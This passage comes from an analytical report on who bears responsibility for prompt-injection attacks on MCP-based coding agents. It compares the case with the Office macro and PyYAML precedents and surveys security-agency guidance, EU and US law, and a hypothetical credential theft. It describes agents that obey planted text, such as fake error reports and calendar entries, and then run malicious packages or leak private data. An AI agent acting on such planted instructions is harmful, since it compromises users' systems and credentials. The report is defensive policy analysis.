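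The block depends on the "Mark of the Web", a label that Windows attaches to files from untrusted places. When someone opens a marked file, Office does not run its macros and no longer offers a button to enable them. Microsoft still lets users run these macros, but they must first deliberately remove the mark in the file's properties. A company can also exempt trusted folders or publishers.

Anthropic's defence of its desktop extensions resembles Microsoft's old position on macros in that both relied on the user to permit a powerful feature. The macro case shows that a vendor can stop relying on user permission without removing the feature, and can persist despite complaints about broken work. It is a closer precedent for client applications than for the protocol. Microsoft made both Office and Windows, so it could both attach the label and enforce it. In an agent, the text may pass through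 software from three or four companies, and no label stays attached throughout.

The comparison also fails because most people who receive a spreadsheet by email can read it without running its macros, while a coding agent often has to run commands after reading outside text. Even Office's label has gaps. Files that OneDrive's sync program downloads don't receive it, and macros in documents that a user had already trusted continued to run.

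### PyYAML: a documented danger

PyYAML is a Python library for reading YAML, a text format common in settings files. Its ordinary loading function could call any Python function named in the text, including functions that run system commands. PyYAML's maintainers intended this, warned about it in bold type from the first release in May 2006, and provided a separate safe function. When someone filed a CVE in 2017, the maintainers objected that the library worked as designed.

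They still changed it, after several attempts. Gaynor (2018), in *CVE for PyYAML RCE-factory API*, reports that version 4.1, released in June 2018, made ordinary loading safe and moved the old behaviour to a function with "danger" in its name. Two days later the project withdrew that version because of "too many problems", as dot Net (2018), in *[ANN] PyYAML-4.1*, announced. Serendipidata, in *Designing Safe APIs*, recalls that the change broke other widely used libraries. McVittie (2019), in *Bug#918890*, a Debian bug report, described the change as good for the security of other packages but incompatible with any program that relied on the old behaviour.

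Version 5.1 introduced a compromise in which ordinary loading still worked but displayed a warning and used a new, supposedly safer method. In July 2020, people found ways to exploit that method too. Since version 6.0, there has been no default, and developers have had to state which loading method they want, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2017-18342*.

This is the closest precedent for the STDIO dispute. In both cases, a library function did what its documentation described, and the harm came from applications that passed it untrusted input. Bustan's proposal for a plainly named flag is nearly the same as PyYAML's "danger" function. The history also supports OX's claim that defaults matter more than documentation. One user's quick search of GitHub, in a discussion that Lightrun reproduces, found about 762,000 files using PyYAML. Some 529,000 used the default method, 220,000 chose the safe one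 and 13,000 explicitly chose the unsafe one. Many of the 529,000 may have read only files that their own developers wrote, so the figure doesn't show how many programs were vulnerable, but it suggests that most developers use the default.

PyYAML had an advantage over MCP because most programs need only data from a YAML file, and the safe function can supply it without running anything. MCP can't offer a similar function for starting local tool servers, since one that starts no programs would be useless. The nearest substitute is a list of approved servers, which each application or deployer would have to write for itself. MCP's maintainers would also have to coordinate the change across official kits for ten programming languages, while PyYAML's maintainers had one library to manage.

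PyYAML's final solution may therefore suit MCP better than its first. The kits could refuse to start a local server until the developer had stated whether its command was fixed in advance or could vary. Existing programs would break visibly, and their developers would have to think about the question once. This requirement, like OX's default, would do little for Windsurf.

### Acting without accepting the blame

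PyYAML's maintainers never conceded that their design was a vulnerability, and they had a reasonable case. Red Hat agrees that serious harm from it requires a second flaw or a badly designed application. But Red Hat still rated the flaw 9.8 out of 10 and told developers to replace the function, and the maintainers changed the library's behavior, without anyone first having to settle who was at fault.

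The STDIO dispute has mostly conflated who caused the problem with who should fix it. OX wants Anthropic to make a change and to accept that it caused the problem. Anthropic replied that the behaviour is expected, which answers only the second demand. A developer who put a command field on a public page without a login deserves most of the blame for a break-in through that page. The maintainers may still have a duty to change the kits, because only they can change what the next developer receives.

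Blame can also shift as parties learn more. Before OX and other researchers reported the same mistake in product after product, MCP's maintainers could reasonably have expected application developers to avoid it. The maintainers now have that evidence and several proposed remedies. If they leave the kits unchanged and another team publishes the same settings page, that team will have ignored a written warning, but the maintainers will have known that such warnings often fail. Similarly, Anthropic has known about the calendar attack involving its desktop extensions since LayerX reported it, while customers who missed the news coverage had no CVE to alert them.

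## What the law and official guidance expect of each party

Government security agencies have published advice on prompt injection and MCP, but companies don't have to follow it. The laws that bind companies cover software in general, so applying those laws to an agent that followed planted text takes some interpretation.

### What the security agencies advise

In its May 2026 paper on MCP, published a month after OX's disclosure, the NSA concluded that the protocol's security is "highly dependent on implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees". In other words, MCP leaves most protections to the people who build or install client applications and tool servers. Logins are optional, access tokens don't have to expire, and implementers decide what to log. Clients and servers have no standard way to exchange role-based permissions, such as one that lets an account read records but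 not delete them. A server that the user has already approved can often gain new abilities without further approval.

The NSA therefore addresses its recommendations to implementers and adopting organisations. It recommends that they check every parameter of a tool call against its expected format and context, confine tools with the operating system's sandboxing features, and treat each tool's output as untrusted input to the next step, even if they have vetted the tool. It also recommends that they log every call and keep an inventory of their tool servers and versions. The agency says organisations can do most of this with standard software, without waiting for MCP to change.

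The paper's warnings about stolen session identifiers are out of date because the July revision removed sessions. The paper also describes MCP as reversing the usual relationship between client and server. That description fits sampling better than an ordinary tool call, where the client application still sends the request. The main conclusion still holds because logins remain optional and the revision did not change how applications start local servers.

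The NSA also counts it as a real security problem when a hostile tool copies private content into a public repository using access the user had granted. GitHub's bounty rules for its MCP server would probably exclude this case.

The NSA also helped write broader advice, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), published on 1 May with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It divides the work among developers, vendors and operators:

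- Developers should build in points where a person can interrupt or approve the agent's work, and give each agent its own identity with minimal permissions.
- Developers and vendors should check third-party components and restrict agents to an approved list of tools and versions. They should also prevent agents from changing their own privileges, which bears directly on attacks like the one on Windsurf.
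- Vendors and operators should use safe defaults, isolate risky agents and monitor what they do. System designers or operators, and never the agent, should decide which actions need human approval.

Under the guidance, organisations should define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies. This may settle who is responsible for an agent within a company, but it doesn't divide responsibility between the company and its suppliers.

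Its strictest advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. A coding agent on a laptop that holds cloud access keys hardly meets those conditions. A company that followed the advice literally would have to move the agent to a separate account or machine, or do without it.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reaches a similar conclusion because a language model can't separate instructions from data. In his article for the centre, David C argues that if a system can't tolerate the risk left after all precautions, it may be a poor use of a language model. He recommends safeguards in ordinary software that limit what the system can do, and favours a rule, much like Biba's, that a model that has read someone's text should have only that person's privileges. An agent reading a crash report would have the rights of an anonymous visitor to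 the shop, who can submit reports but can't run anything on the developer's laptop.

David C also warns buyers about products that promise to "stop" prompt injection. The joint guidance, which his agency co-wrote, recommends injection filters, but only as one layer among several.

### Who counts as a manufacturer in the European Union

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. It covers "products with digital elements", including software supplied on its own. The manufacturer is whoever develops such a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name or trademark, even free of charge.

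The product must also reach the EU market in the course of a commercial activity. Giving software away can count as commercial if the supplier uses it to make money from other services. The maker of a commercial coding agent is therefore a manufacturer. A company that publishes a free local tool server to attract subscribers to its paid service probably is too, but a volunteer who gives a server away is not.

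A company that substantially modifies someone else's product and then supplies it to others takes on a manufacturer's duties for the part it changed, or for the whole product if the change affects its overall security. A deployer that sets up an agent only for its own staff does not supply it to the market, so these rules do not apply to it. A registry does not become a supplier just by hosting software in an open repository.

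It is harder to tell which remote services the Act covers. It treats a remote service as part of a product only if the manufacturer developed the service, or had it developed under its responsibility, and the product could not perform one of its functions without it. Anthropic's hosted models seem to be covered as part of Claude Code, since the program can't work without them. Cursor also depends on models that other companies developed, and it is less clear that these run under Cursor's responsibility. An error tracker that the user chooses to connect is probably not part of the editor. Many medium-sized and large cloud providers have separate security duties under the EU's NIS2 Directive.

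### Duties to repair and report

Most of a manufacturer's duties under the Act begin on 11 December 2027. Before supplying a product, the manufacturer must assess its security risks under both intended and reasonably foreseeable use. The Act defines foreseeable use by what people are likely to do, so a manufacturer could not easily assume that every user reads every approval prompt. The Act's technical requirements apply where the assessment shows they are relevant. They include secure default settings, a limited attack surface and no known exploitable vulnerabilities at the time of supply.

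The manufacturer must then deal with vulnerabilities for a support period of at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. It must also have a policy for handling reports from outside researchers.

These duties extend to other people's components, including free open-source ones. A manufacturer must take care that a component does not weaken its product. If the manufacturer finds a vulnerability in a component, it must tell the maintainers, deal with the problem in its own product and share any fix it has written. In the STDIO dispute, this places the first duty on application makers, and MCP's maintainers take a similar position. An application maker could not excuse an open settings page on the grounds that the official kit starts whatever program it receives.

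The Act defines a vulnerability as "a weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit, with no exception for intended behaviour. A regulator could still accept that a documented feature is not a weakness, but the vendor's own judgement would not settle the question.

Reporting duties started earlier, on 11 September 2026, the date set in the Act, as The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) confirms. The online platform for submitting reports was running by 14 September, according to Markovic's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026). Each report goes to a national computer security incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

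| Report | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available | Within one month of the fuller notification |

The reporting duties cover products already on the market. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* adds that the duties continue after the manufacturer stops supporting a product, although manufacturers don't have to search old products for problems.

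A vulnerability is "actively exploited" only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. LayerX's demonstration with its own calendar entry would not qualify. Once there is such evidence, the manufacturer must inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves. If the manufacturer is slow, the national response team may inform them instead. These warnings partly make up for the missing CVE in cases like LayerX's, but only after someone has been attacked. Before then, researchers may send a rejected report to a national team or to ENISA, but neither has to order a fix.

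The European Commission published guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act on 27 July 2026. The guidance is not binding, but Jones Day expects the authorities that enforce the Act to look to it (*EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). As of mid-September, the EU had published no harmonised technical standards for the Act, according to Fermigier's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). A product that meets such a standard is presumed to comply with the Act. Until one exists, each manufacturer has to work out for itself what secure default settings mean for an agent that runs commands.

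### Lighter duties for open-source stewards

The official MCP kits are free, open-source components meant for use in other people's products. Under the European Union's Act, such a component counts as supplied to the market only if its original manufacturer makes money from it. Financial support from companies, or code written by their employees, does not by itself make the project commercial. The manufacturer's duties therefore probably do not apply to the kits, even though many commercial products depend on them.

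The Act has a separate category, the open-source software steward, for organisations behind such projects. A steward is a legal person, other than a manufacturer, that provides sustained support for specific open-source products intended for commercial use and ensures their viability. The recitals, which explain the Act's purpose, mention foundations and also businesses that publish open-source software. The Linux Foundation entity that houses MCP is the most obvious candidate, and Anthropic might qualify too. Individual maintainers cannot be stewards because they are not legal persons in this sense.

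A steward must have a written security policy that encourages secure development and effective vulnerability handling, and must cooperate with the authorities on request. It must report actively exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that it is involved in developing the software, as ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) also explains. Its duties for severe incidents are narrower and concern the systems it provides for development. The Act exempts stewards from its fines.

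None of this requires MCP's maintainers to adopt the safer default that OX wants. An authority could ask how the project's policy deals with a mistake that developers keep repeating, and the steward would have to produce the policy. But the Act gives the steward considerable freedom to decide what the policy contains.

### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

The Cyber Resilience Act is enforced mainly by regulators. People who have suffered damage can seek compensation under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026. If a country is late, its courts will generally have to keep applying the older rules, because a directive does not by itself let one private party sue another. The new rules cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so they would not help anyone harmed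 by a version supplied in summer 2026.

The directive expressly treats software as a product, whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud. Information is not a product, so the directive covers the program that acted on a fake error report but not the report itself. The manufacturer is liable for damage caused by a defect even if it was not careless. A component's manufacturer can also be liable if the component was defective and the main manufacturer integrated it or agreed to its integration. Under the recitals, a manufacturer does not agree to integration merely by making a connection technically possible or recommending a brand. An editor's maker would therefore not be liable for every tool server that a user can connect.

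A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable use, its effects on connected products and any relevant cybersecurity requirements. Under the recitals, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A vendor could argue that people are not entitled to expect immunity from prompt injection because no vendor can offer it. A claimant could better argue that people are entitled to expect the vendor to limit the damage, for example by keeping an agent away from saved passwords.

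Claimants normally have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. However, the directive requires a court to presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, so a breach of the Cyber Resilience Act could help a claimant. The manufacturer can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence does not cover defects that were discoverable but hard to fix, and prompt injection has been public knowledge since 2022.

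The directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a commercial product and it causes damage, the claimant can sue the company but not the volunteers who wrote the component. This rule is again close to the position of MCP's maintainers, although it determines only who must pay compensation, not who should change the code.

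### Negligence, product liability and contracts in the United States

The United States has no general federal law on who pays for harm from insecure software, so most claims depend on state law. The main federal anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, lets some victims sue the attacker, but they cannot use it to sue over negligent software design. The attacker may be impossible to find.

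In a negligence claim, the victim must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the harm. A court may treat published guidance as evidence of what a reasonable company would have done, even though the guidance is not law. The attacker's crime does not necessarily relieve the defendant of liability, because a court can hold a company responsible for failing to guard against a foreseeable crime.

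A bigger obstacle is the economic loss rule, under which many states bar negligence claims for purely financial harm, with varying exceptions. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), Pennsylvania's highest court let a medical centre's employees sue it after criminals stole their personal data from its computers. The court held that an employer that collects such data must take reasonable care to protect it, and that the rule did not bar the claim.

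Product liability claims focus on the product instead of the company's conduct. In many states, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. If the maker already offers a sandbox or a stricter mode, the claimant may be able to cite it as that alternative. Courts have disagreed over whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), which followed the death of a teenager who had used a chatbot, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed where they concerned the app's design and not the ideas it expressed. That early ruling decided only whether the case could continue, and the economic loss rule does not bar claims over a death.

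Contracts often limit what customers can recover. Open-source licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 supply software "as is" and disclaim liability for damage, and commercial terms commonly cap it. In *Mortenson v. Timberline Software* (2000), a construction company bid $1.95 million too low because of a bug in Timberline's estimating program. Washington's highest court enforced the licence's limit on damages, although Timberline had already given a corrected version to some other customers.

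Many states refuse to enforce these limits in cases of gross negligence, meaning an extreme lack of care. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta Air Lines pursue a gross negligence claim against the security company CrowdStrike, whose faulty update had crashed computers worldwide the year before. The limits also generally bind only the parties to the contract, so a shop's customers are not bound by terms the shop accepted from the maker of its coding tools.

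None of these cases involved prompt injection. No US court appears to have ruled on who must pay when planted text takes over an agent, so any statement about the outcome of such a case is a prediction.

### A developer's stolen credentials

Suppose that in early 2028, when all these EU rules apply, the developer from the web-shop example asks a newly released version of a commercial coding agent to fix the open errors. As in the agentjacking study, the agent runs a package recommended in a stranger's fake report, but this package steals the shop's cloud access keys. The attacker uses the keys to run up a large bill.

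In the EU, the editor's maker is a manufacturer under the Cyber Resilience Act. It should have assessed this risk before supplying the product, because researchers had published the attack in June 2026. Once it learns of the theft, it would probably have to send an early warning within 24 hours. It might object that following a repair suggestion is intended behaviour, not a vulnerability. But the Act also requires reports of severe incidents, including those in which malicious code runs on a user's systems because the product's security has failed. The maker could dispute that its product's security failed, and no authority has yet settled that argument.

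The other parties have less to do under the Act. The error tracker's web service is not part of the editor, but if its provider supplies customers with software that needs the service to work, the Act might cover the service as part of that software. The organisation behind MCP has at most a steward's duties under the Act, and the shop, which only uses the agent, has no duties under it. But if the stolen keys gave access to customers' personal data, the shop may have to notify the data protection authority under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

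The developer would probably get nothing under the Product Liability Directive. Only individuals can claim compensation under it, so the shop cannot claim if it is a company. The Directive covers the destruction or corruption of data, which it distinguishes from a leak, and it excludes data used for professional purposes. The cloud bill is a financial loss that did not result from any kind of damage the Directive lists. The shop would have to rely on its contracts or on national negligence law.

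A hobbyist would have a much better claim if the same package had erased their family photographs. The manufacturer could not reduce its liability by blaming the attacker, because the directive does not allow a reduction for a third party's contribution. The manufacturer could seek a reduction if the hobbyist had been careless, perhaps by approving an obviously dangerous command. It could not use its terms of service to exclude the claim.

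In the United States, the shop would probably start with its contract with the editor's maker, which might cap compensation at a small sum. Both the contract and the economic loss rule could block a negligence claim for the cloud bill. If neither did, the shop could cite Tenet's research, the agencies' guidance and any similar reports that the maker had rejected as intended behaviour. Those rejections would not prove negligence, but they could show that the maker knew of the risk. The maker would reply that the developer connected the error tracker and either approved the command or turned off the approval prompts. Many states reduce compensation in proportion to the claimant's own fault.

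The shop would have a weaker claim against the error tracker, which delivered the report as designed and did not run the package. Suing MCP's maintainers would be harder still, because the kit's licence disclaims liability and the agent ran the package with its own command tool. If customers' data was also stolen, the customers would most likely sue the shop, because they dealt with it directly. The shop could then be liable for the loss and have little chance of recovering it from the companies that built the agent.
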